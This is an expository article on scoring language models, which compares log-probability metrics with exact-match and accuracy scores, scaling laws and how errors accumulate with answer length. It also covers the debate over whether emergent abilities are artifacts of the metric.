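# Why log-probability scores give smoother and more predictable curves than exact-match scores in language model evaluation

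## How a language model's answers are scored

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and score the results in two broad ways. They can look up the probability the model gives to the correct answer, or have the model write an answer and check whether it is right.

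As models grow, the log-probability of the correct answer usually improves a little with every increase in size, while the share of correct answers can stay near zero across several sizes and then climb steeply. An ability is usually called "emergent" when small models lack it, large models have it, and extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted it. Researchers disagree about how much of emergence is due to the models and how much to the scoring method. Training a large model is expensive, so developers want to know beforehand what it will be able to do. They therefore look for proxy metrics, which are easier to obtain or steadier than the score they care about and can predict it.

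A smooth curve can still bend unexpectedly, so smoothness doesn't guarantee predictability. Neither property is enough to make a score useful. Users of a coding model care whether its code runs, and the model's probability of writing a correct program can rise a thousandfold, from one in a billion to one in a million, without anyone ever seeing that program.

### Tokens and probabilities

Language models read and write in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities form the next-token distribution.

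An answer usually runs to several tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_m$,

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}p(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the earlier tokens of the answer. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum: −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. This sum is the answer log-probability, also known as the log-likelihood. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. It is convenient for long answers. An answer of 200 tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.0000000007 and a log-probability of about −21. Taking the logarithm also affects the shape of the curves, because token errors compound in the product but only add up in the sum.

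In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain how their widely used open-source testing library, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, computes an answer's log-probability. The library runs the question and answer through the model together in one pass, without having it generate any text, and reads the probability assigned to the actual next token at each position.

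Writing needs a rule for choosing tokens. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token at each step, appends it to the text and repeats, so the same prompt should give the same output every time. Sampling draws the next token at random from the distribution, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. (Developers often sharpen or flatten the distribution first, with a setting called temperature. The numbers below assume that they leave it alone.)

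Greedy decoding can miss the most likely whole answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces an answer with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, although the best answer starting with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

### Loss and scaling curves

Developers also score models on ordinary text that has no questions in it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives a small example with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Show the model the first three words and look up the probability it gives to "chocolate". If that is 0.10, the token contributes −ln 0.10 = 2.30. The average of these contributions over all $N$ tokens of a text is the loss, or cross-entropy:

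$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

A lower loss is better. Many papers report perplexity, which is $e^{L}$. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats loss and perplexity as equivalent, which is valid because each determines the other. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

The loss has an awkward dependence on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token leaves the model with fewer and harder predictions, so two models with different tokenizers can have different losses per token even if they give the whole text the same probability. Bits per byte removes the problem. It takes the total negative log-probability, converts it to base 2, and divides by the length of the text in bytes, which no tokenizer can change:

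$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{-\sum_i \ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})}{B\,\ln 2}.$$

*TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, defines $B$ in this formula as the byte length of the original text. It warns that the score comes out too low if the software cuts a document short but still counts its full length.

A scaling curve plots performance against model size, amount of data or training compute. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) estimates compute with the standard approximation $C\approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Training a model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about $6\times10^{20}$ arithmetic operations.

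The loss falls along such a curve with surprising regularity. Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed this systematically in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues refined the result in 2022 into advice on how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. The textbook form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it, is a power law:

$$L(C)=L_\infty+A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

$L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants that researchers fit to the data. Subtract the floor, take logarithms, and the curve becomes a straight line with slope $-\alpha$:

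$$\log(L-L_\infty)=\log A-\alpha\log C.$$

A straight line is easy to extrapolate, which is a large part of why loss is considered predictable. The exponent $\alpha$ tends to be small, though. With an illustrative value of $\alpha=0.05$, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about a million times the compute.

The law is empirical. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler version without the floor and finds an approximate power law for ordinary left-to-right models over the budgets it covers. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason for the pattern unclear, and *From Approximation to Emergence* advises treating the law as a local model because the slope can differ between experimental regimes.

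How predictable a loss curve is also depends on what is on the horizontal axis. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two line segments to these losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier line would have given badly wrong predictions, even though loss is a continuous score. This doesn't refute the power law, because a plot against dates mixes growth in compute with better training methods and data. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer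 that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o.

Loss also reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It is independent of the later reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

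Schaeffer and colleagues stress that an answer's log-probability is measured on a single question, whereas the power law describes an average over a large amount of text. The average can fall smoothly even when the log-probabilities for individual questions change irregularly.

### One question, scored every way

Asked "What is the capital of Australia?", a model might give Canberra a probability of 0.20, Sydney 0.30, Melbourne 0.04 and Perth 0.01. The remaining 0.45 is spread over all other possible replies, none more likely than Sydney. For simplicity, we assume each city name is a single token that ends the answer.

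The answer log-probability is ln 0.20 = −1.61. In base 2, with the sign reversed, that is 2.32 bits. "Canberra" is eight bytes long, so the score is about 0.29 bits per byte. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) replace a benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, calculated on the correct answer alone. Wrong answers affect both numbers only by taking probability away from the right one.

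The choice-normalized probability brings the listed options in. It divides the correct option's probability by the total for all the options:

$$q_{\text{correct}}=\frac{P(\text{correct option}\mid x)}{\sum_j P(\text{option}_j\mid x)}=\frac{0.20}{0.55}=0.36.$$

It therefore depends on how the wrong options move, and it would stay at 0.36 if all four cities gained probability in the same proportion. The Brier score starts from the same normalized probabilities $q_j$ and adds up their squared distances from the truth, where the truth is 1 for Canberra and 0 for the rest:

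$$\text{Brier}=\sum_j\big(\mathbb{1}[j\text{ is correct}]-q_j\big)^2\approx 0.71.$$

A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible is 2. (The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false.)

Multiple-choice accuracy asks only which option came first:

$$\text{accuracy}=\mathbb{1}\big[\text{correct option}=\arg\max_j\, \text{score}(\text{option}_j)\big].$$

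Sydney has the highest probability, so the model scores 0 on this question. Its accuracy on a whole benchmark is the average of these 0s and 1s. This example compares the options' raw probabilities. Evaluators often divide each option's log-probability by its length to keep short options from being chosen just because they are short, but this correction has its own faults.

Exact match is 1 if the text the model generates equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. With greedy decoding, the model writes "Sydney" and scores 0.

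With sampling, the same model writes "Canberra" one time in five, so its pass rate is 0.20. In general the pass rate $p$ is the total probability of all outputs that pass, which for a programming task can include an enormous number of different programs. Nobody can list them all, so evaluators estimate $p$ by running the model repeatedly. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

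$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,$$

or 0.67 for five attempts at $p=0.20$.

Now let the model improve in two steps, with Melbourne and Perth left as they are.

| Score | Canberra 0.20, Sydney 0.30 | Canberra 0.28, Sydney 0.29 | Canberra 0.30, Sydney 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer log-probability | −1.61 | −1.27 | −1.20 |
| Bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Choice-normalized probability | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
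| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Pass rate | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| pass@5 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact match, greedy decoding | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first step raises Canberra's probability by 0.08, which noticeably changes every score in the upper six rows but leaves the bottom two at zero. The second step adds only 0.02 and barely changes the upper six, but the bottom two go from zero to full marks because Canberra is now more probable than Sydney.

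The bottom rows are still accurate, because someone who uses this model with greedy decoding sees "Sydney" in the first two cases and "Canberra" in the third, and exact match scores that output. A jump on one question does not imply a jump on a benchmark. If a thousand questions switch from wrong to right at a thousand different model sizes, their average score rises gradually. It rises suddenly only if many of them switch at around the same size.

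### Two distinctions that often get merged

Whether a score can take intermediate values on a single question is a separate matter from whether an evaluator obtains it from probabilities or from generated text. The table above contains two exceptions to the pattern that scores from probabilities are smooth and scores from generated text are jumpy.

| | Continuous | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Read from probabilities | Answer log-probability, bits per byte, choice-normalized probability, Brier score | Multiple-choice accuracy |
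| Based on generated text | Pass rate, pass@k | Exact match |

Multiple-choice accuracy causes most of the trouble. Papers describe it as log-likelihood scoring, which is true but a little misleading. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), for example, reports bits per byte on ordinary text, while on multiple-choice benchmarks it scores each candidate answer by its log-likelihood and then reports accuracy. Both sets of results start from log-probabilities, but accuracy records only whether the right answer scored highest, so what is true of that answer's log-probability need not be true of accuracy.

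The pass rate is the opposite case, a continuous score computed from generated text. A single attempt either succeeds or fails, so intermediate values appear only over many attempts. The terminology is confusing because evaluators often report "pass@1 under greedy decoding", as *TokEval* does for the programming benchmark HumanEval. Greedy decoding gives one fixed output per problem, so each problem scores either 0 or 1, and the result is not a pass rate in the sense above.

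The harness that Biderman and colleagues maintain can compute a greedy exact match without generating any text. It feeds the model the reference answer and checks whether each token was the most likely one at that point. If every token was, greedy decoding would have produced the same string. This works for short, fixed answers, but not when the model writes out its reasoning first, as it usually does on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, because the final answer then depends on reasoning that the model hasn't generated yet.

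The choice of score often depends on how much computation it takes and whether log-probabilities are available. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, count one pass through the model to score a correct answer, one pass per option for multiple choice, and one pass per token for generation. They cut evaluation time by a factor of more than 35 on average by converting generation benchmarks into the formats that need fewer passes. Biderman and colleagues note that many commercial services do not expose log-probabilities, so outside evaluators who use those services can score only the generated text.

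### Scoring the score

Developers also need a way to judge whether a benchmark score is any use for making decisions, and for that they have decision accuracy. Say a team has several candidate training datasets. It trains a small model on each, ranks them by benchmark score, and hopes that large models would come out in the same order. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of datasets for which this holds:

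$$\text{decision accuracy}=\frac{\text{number of pairs with }\Delta_{\text{small}}\,\Delta_{\text{large}}>0}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

For each pair, $\Delta_{\text{small}}$ is the benchmark score of the small model trained on the first dataset minus that of the small model trained on the second, and $\Delta_{\text{large}}$ is the same difference between the two large models. Their product is positive when the same dataset gives the higher score at both sizes. Heineman and colleagues use 25 datasets, which make 300 pairs. If the small models rank 240 of those pairs in the same order as the large models, decision accuracy is 0.80. Random guessing would give about 0.50.

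## How exact match turns steady improvement into a jump

A model that gets each digit of a ten-digit sum right 80% of the time gets eight digits right on average, but it gets all ten right only about 11% of the time, because $0.8^{10}\approx 0.11$. At 95% per digit, it gets the whole sum right about 60% of the time. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) builds a short mathematical argument on this arithmetic to show how a steadily falling loss can produce an exact-match score that seems to jump suddenly.

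### From loss to exact match

The argument starts with a power law for the loss. (Below, $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer, as in their paper, and $\ell$ is the loss per token.) For a model with $N$ parameters,

$$\ell(N)=\left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $c$ is the size at which the loss equals 1 and $\alpha$ is positive. This version has no floor. Schaeffer and colleagues use it only as an illustration, and any loss that falls smoothly would do.

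Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability of the right token:

$$p=e^{-\ell}.$$

If every token has this same probability of being right, independently of the others, then the whole answer is right with probability

$$p^L=e^{-L\ell}.$$

This is the expected exact-match score. For comparison, they use the token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to replace, insert or delete to turn the model's answer into the reference answer. If each digit is a token, 4831 is at a distance of 1 from 4821, although exact match gives it zero. Leaving insertions and deletions aside, the expected distance is

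$$L(1-p).$$

(The paper's appendix prints $L(1-\varepsilon)$ with $\varepsilon$ as the error probability. It should be $L\varepsilon$.)

Now let the answer have ten tokens, and let the loss halve with every tenfold increase in model size.

| Model size | Loss per token | Probability of each token | Answer log-probability | Exact match | Expected token errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.6 | 0.20 | −16 | 0.0000001 | 8.0 |
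| 10× | 0.8 | 0.45 | −8 | 0.0003 | 5.5 |
| 100× | 0.4 | 0.67 | −4 | 0.018 | 3.3 |
| 1,000× | 0.2 | 0.82 | −2 | 0.135 | 1.8 |
| 10,000× | 0.1 | 0.90 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| 100,000× | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The first tenfold increase removes more token errors than any later one and multiplies exact match by about 3,000. On a test of 1,000 questions, however, the six models would average about 0, 0.3, 18, 135, 368 and 607 correct answers, so an evaluator with only the two smallest would probably record zero for both. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute apparent jumps partly to small test sets and partly to having too few models in the range where the score climbs.

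Exact match for an answer of $L$ tokens is $\exp\!\big(-L(c/N)^{\alpha}\big)$. On a logarithmic size axis, a longer answer shifts this curve to the right without changing its shape. In the example, a model must be exactly ten times larger to reach the same score on twenty-token answers as on ten-token answers. One-token answers follow the same curve but start partway up, because blind guessing among ten digits already gives a loss of 2.3 on that token, and the flat part requires a loss of about 8.

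The curve's maximum steepness depends only on $\alpha$. The curve is steepest where exact match is 0.37, and there it gains about $0.85\,\alpha$ per tenfold increase in size. In the example, $\alpha$ is about 0.30, so the gain is about 25 percentage points. With $\alpha=0.05$, the illustrative value given earlier for loss on ordinary text, the gain would be about 4 points, too small to look like a jump. So $p^L$ can't turn a slow power law into a sudden ability by itself. The loss on the answer's tokens also has to fall quickly, and the formula doesn't explain why it would.

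### The same information on another scale

For a single question, the link between answer log-probability and exact match can be stated without any assumption about errors. Suppose that only one string $y$ counts as correct, including the token that ends the answer, and that the evaluator samples from the model's unmodified distribution. The model then writes $y$ with probability $P(y\mid x)$, and since exact match is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the same number:

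$$\ln \mathbb{E}[\text{exact match}]=\ln P(y\mid x)=\text{answer log-probability}.$$

Anyone who knows the log-probability of the correct answer can calculate the chance of sampling it, and vice versa. The practical difference is in measuring low probabilities. A single pass through the model is enough to measure a log-probability of −16, while getting one correct sample would take about nine million attempts on average.

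This equivalence no longer holds when scores are averaged over a benchmark, so the two metrics can rank models differently. For example, on a benchmark of two questions, a model with a log-probability of −1 on both has an expected exact match of 0.37. A model with log-probabilities of −0.1 and −3 has a worse average log-probability, −1.55, but a better expected exact match, (0.90 + 0.05)/2 ≈ 0.48. A very low probability on one correct answer greatly lowers the average log-probability, but it can lower the exact-match total by at most one point.

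The equivalence also requires a single acceptable string. Majumdar (2026) points out in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that many programs meet the same specification while differing in variable names, formatting or algorithm. A model could write working code every time and still give any particular program a tiny probability.

### Thresholds under greedy decoding

Under greedy decoding, a model produces the right answer only if each of its tokens is the likeliest at its position. The score therefore depends on the smallest lead over the strongest competitor anywhere in the answer:

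$$\text{margin}=\min_i\Big[\ln p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})-\max_{v\neq y_i}\ln p(v\mid x,y_{<i})\Big].$$

Here $y_{<i}$ stands for the answer's tokens before position $i$, and $v$ runs over all the other tokens the model could choose. The model gets the question right if the margin is above zero.

An answer's log-probability sums over every token, while its margin depends only on the worst token, so an answer can score well on one and badly on the other. Suppose an answer has ten tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. Its total probability is only 0.006, but greedy decoding always produces it because a rival token can have a probability of at most 0.4. Now suppose nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.45, against a rival with 0.50. This answer's total probability is 0.41, almost seventy times as high, but greedy decoding never produces it because it picks the rival.

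Greedy decoding gives a different result in the worked example. If a single rival token holds all the remaining probability at each position, greedy decoding picks the right token only when that token's probability is above 0.5. The probability is 0.45 at the second size and 0.67 at the third, so the greedy score on this question goes from 0 to 1, while the sampled score rises only from 0.0003 to 0.018.

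Noise softens the step. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) also gives a single rival all the remaining probability, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to both tokens' log-probabilities. If the right token has probability $q$, it wins with probability

$$f(q)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln q-\ln(1-q)}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.1$, the right token wins 8% of the time at $q=0.45$ and 92% of the time at $q=0.55$. A single rival is the hardest case. If several rivals share the remaining probability, the right token can win with much less than half.

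A benchmark score averages many of these steps. If question $j$ goes from wrong to right at model size $N_j$ and stays right, the score at size $N$ is the share of questions with $N_j\le N$, so the benchmark's curve is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds $N_j$. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve on a logarithmic axis. If the standard deviation is one factor of ten, model size has to grow more than 8,000-fold to raise the score from 2.5% to 97.5%. If the standard deviation is a tenth of that distance on the axis, 2.5-fold growth is enough. If the benchmark combines an easy group of questions with a hard group, the score climbs twice, with a plateau in between.

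Four-digit additions all resemble each other, so their thresholds are probably closer together than those of questions in a general-knowledge exam. Real curves are also less regular than this, because a question can flip back to wrong when a wrong token gains probability faster than the right one.

### Are token errors independent?

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that token errors are not independent, but defend the assumption because it reproduces the general shape of published curves. In their appendix, they also say that a constant error probability per token is empirically false, and they acknowledge that the approximation they use to reach $p^L$ is not rigorous.

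Dependence between errors affects exact match less than this suggests. Each factor in an answer's probability is already conditional on all earlier tokens being right, so the product is exact however strongly the errors depend on one another. The formula $p^L$ adds only the assumption that the factors are equal. Dependence matters more for token edit distance, because the model continues from faulty text after its first wrong token, and $L(1-p)$ assumes that it makes no more mistakes there than it would have otherwise.

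Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this on tasks with many steps. They first worked out what a constant and independent step accuracy $p$ would imply. A model would complete $t$ steps without error with probability $p^t$, so its success rate would fall to $s$ after about

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. At $p=0.99$ the model has an even chance of getting through 69 steps, and at $p=0.999$ it has an even chance of getting through 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer.

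They then designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt includes a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested, apart from the two smallest, were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

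To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Even after a completely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone lowered it. Accuracy fell further as they added more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but these models still showed self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

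The harm from length can lower the chance of a flawless run, but self-conditioning can't, because it starts only after a mistake, when the run has already failed. Self-conditioning does raise the number of mistakes, which makes $L(1-p)$ too optimistic. It also matters when a model could still recover, for example during long reasoning before a final answer. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three benchmarks for AI agents (models that act over many steps) and estimated that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They caution that whether a step in such tasks is correct is often a matter of judgment.

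They also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If accuracy had been the same at every step, it would have been about 99.99% per step for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet, a difference that a test of single steps would hardly detect.

### How accuracy falls with length

If $p^L$ were right, accuracy would decline exponentially as answers get longer. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had leading models replace letters according to a rule, add integers and multiply strings of operators from quantum mechanics. Accuracy fell faster than exponentially and collapsed around a characteristic length. They describe it with

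$$\exp\!\big(-\beta L\,a^{L-1}\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the initial error rate and $a$ measures how errors build up. Setting $a=1$ gives back the exponential. To take made-up values, $\beta=0.001$ and $a=1.02$ give 49% accuracy at 100 tokens and practically none at 200. Without the build-up, accuracy would be 90% and 82%.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also report that a constant error rate fits poorly. They ran about 200,000 prompts on three reasoning models, with eight tasks that included addition, list reversal and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier tokens. If it is slightly off, it is off in the same way at every step, so errors are correlated, and the output goes wrong only when the accumulated error crosses a threshold. Their formula has one parameter $r$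 for the noise and another, $q$, for the number of directions in which the model can plausibly err. For $q=2$ it reduces to

$$1-e^{-1/(rL^2)}.$$

With $r=0.0001$, this gives 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant error rate that also gives 63% at length 100 would give 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200, so the threshold produces a longer plateau and a sharper drop.

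The formula fit most of their data well, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition. It worked again when the prompt forced the model to follow a fixed procedure, so Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model was using different methods for different lengths. It remains unclear how strongly the errors are correlated, since a version of the formula that assumes uncorrelated attention errors fit about equally well.

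Such a cliff also affects scaling curves. If a benchmark's answers are all about the same length, and a larger model moves the cliff past that length, exact match should rise more abruptly than $p^L$ predicts.

Both experiments used repetitive tasks, and other text may behave differently. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy in long outputs generally declines more slowly than $p^L$, because only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and these carry most of the risk of error. Concentrating the risk would not slow the decline by itself. With a 1% error rate on each of 100 tokens, the chance of a flawless answer is 37%, and with all the risk on nine tokens at 11% each, it is 35%. The slower decline also requires their hypothesis that the number of these key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues call their model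 descriptive and have not fitted it to a benchmark.

### Failure rates on real tasks

The same dispute has arisen over longer work such as programming. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need. If so, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, and the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

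Gus Hamilton later fitted a more flexible curve that lets the failure rate change during a task, and found that for every model the rate fell as the task went on. In February 2026, Ord accepted this finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

The retreat may have been premature, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks have a success rate of 0.99 per step and the other half 0.90. Average success at ten steps is 63%. If every task had the same constant failure rate, that would imply about 1% success at 100 steps. The mixture gives 18%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easy half. The failure rate seems to decline even though it is constant within every task. Ord already raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao (2026), in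 *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against length can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however precisely METR measures the curve.

Zhao uses repeated runs to avoid the problem. If a task has a constant failure rate $\lambda$, succeeding at it twice is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long with the same failure rate, because $e^{-\lambda t}\cdot e^{-\lambda t}=e^{-2\lambda t}$. This also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. If the failure rate rises as a task goes on, two successes at the short task are more likely than one at the long task.

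Zhao finds this for all five of the strongest models in METR's earlier data release, using pairs of runs from different batches. In the newer release, it holds for three of the five strong models that allow the same comparison. In a looser comparison that uses all pairs of runs, it holds for nine out of ten models, but for none of them when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people were timed on. The results also depend on assumptions that can't be tested with this data, such as that runs of the same task are independent. Even if the result were firm, agents might become more likely to fail as they go along, or a task that takes a person twice as long might simply be more than twice as hard for an agent. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

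## The argument that emergent abilities come from the metric

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They expect its scaling curve to stay near random guessing up to some model size and then rise well above it.

Their examples come mainly from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Several of the tasks belong to BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200. The table lists some of the cases, with the sizes of the smallest model that succeeded and the next smaller model in its family.

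| Task | Family | Next smaller model | First to succeed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 1.9× |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 13× |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 10× |
| TruthfulQA (answering questions truthfully) | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 39× |
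| Word in Context (whether a word means the same in two sentences) | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9× |

Most of these gaps in model size are wide. Gopher has no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so its results can't show whether truthfulness rose suddenly or gradually between those sizes.

GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context benchmark, and its developers suspected its architecture or training objective. PaLM later succeeded without the changes they had suggested, apparently because it was larger. But on 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

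### The loss on six emergent tasks

Wei and colleagues had themselves noted that exact match on long answers can make a series of small improvements look like emergence. They thought this explanation was incomplete at best, because scores also jump on classification tasks, where the model only picks an option.

In an appendix, "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots the loss on the correct answer next to the reported score for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence. On all six tasks, the loss fell with scale even among the small models that scored near chance, so those models were improving in a way that the score missed.

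On three of the tasks, the model writes its answer: arithmetic with modified rules, transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), and unscrambling words. Models with up to about 27 billion parameters got almost everything wrong, but their loss improved with size, so the loss showed progress earlier than the error rate did. The loss curves weren't straight lines, however, because they had an "elbow" at the size where the error rate began to drop.

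The falling loss is harder to interpret on the other three tasks, which are multiple choice. Wei and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of the right and wrong options improved together at first, even though the options' probabilities add up to 1. They explain this by saying that larger models give less extreme probabilities. For example, a small model might always give one of two options 0.99 and the other 0.01, and favor the right one half the time. The right option's average log-probability is then (−0.01 − 4.61)/2 = −2.31, and so is the wrong option's. A larger model that always gives both options 0.5 scores −0.69 on each, which is a big improvement in log-probability even though neither model identifies the right option better than chance.

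For LaMDA, the two log-probabilities separated at a larger model size, and accuracy rose substantially at that size. Wei and colleagues concluded that accuracy and exact match can hide improvements in the loss. They also said they could not tell from the loss why the scores jump, or at what size.

### The argument in four steps

A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues drew a much stronger conclusion. They define emergence by its sharpness and its unpredictability, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

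1. Smoothness: as models grow, the probabilities they give to correct tokens improve smoothly and predictably.
2. Distortion: exact match and multiple-choice accuracy turn this smooth improvement into a sharp change in the score.
3. Rescoring: if researchers keep the models' outputs and change only the metric, the sharp change disappears.
4. Conclusion: the sharp change comes from the metric and doesn't require any sudden change in the models.

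Three-digit addition shows how well this can work. According to figures from earlier work that Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite, models with about 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of the sums right. If exact match follows $\exp(-L(c/N)^{\alpha})$, then $-\ln(\text{accuracy})$ is a power law in model size. For the three models it is 4.61, 2.53 and 0.22. A power law through the first two points has an exponent of about 0.91 and predicts 79% for the third. (This is a calculation in hindsight from three rounded figures. If the smallest model had scored 1.5%, the prediction would have been 71%.)

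The exponent in the same calculation is 0.91, far higher than the 0.05 used earlier to illustrate loss on ordinary text. Exact match doesn't explain why these models got better at sums so quickly.

If a jump in scores disappears when the same outputs are rescored with a different metric, that doesn't show that the original metric alone caused it. Similarly, if a student's marks rise from 45 to 55 and the pass mark is 50, the change from fail to pass depends on both the marks and the pass mark. Raising the pass mark to 60 would remove the change, but that doesn't make the pass mark its only cause.

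### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored twice

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

They scored the same outputs by exact match and by token edit distance. As model size increased, exact match on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply, while token edit distance improved steadily. Increasing the answer length raised the edit distance roughly in proportion and reduced accuracy roughly geometrically, as their model predicts.

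Keeping the outputs fixed is the best feature of this design, because it rules out differences in prompting or decoding. Its weakness is that it includes only four model sizes, with a 26-fold gap between the last two, so a curve can look smooth because it has too few points to show irregularities. Berti and colleagues also see irregularities in some of the edit-distance curves. They object that Schaeffer and colleagues judge the match with their mathematical model by eye, without error bounds or a statistical test.

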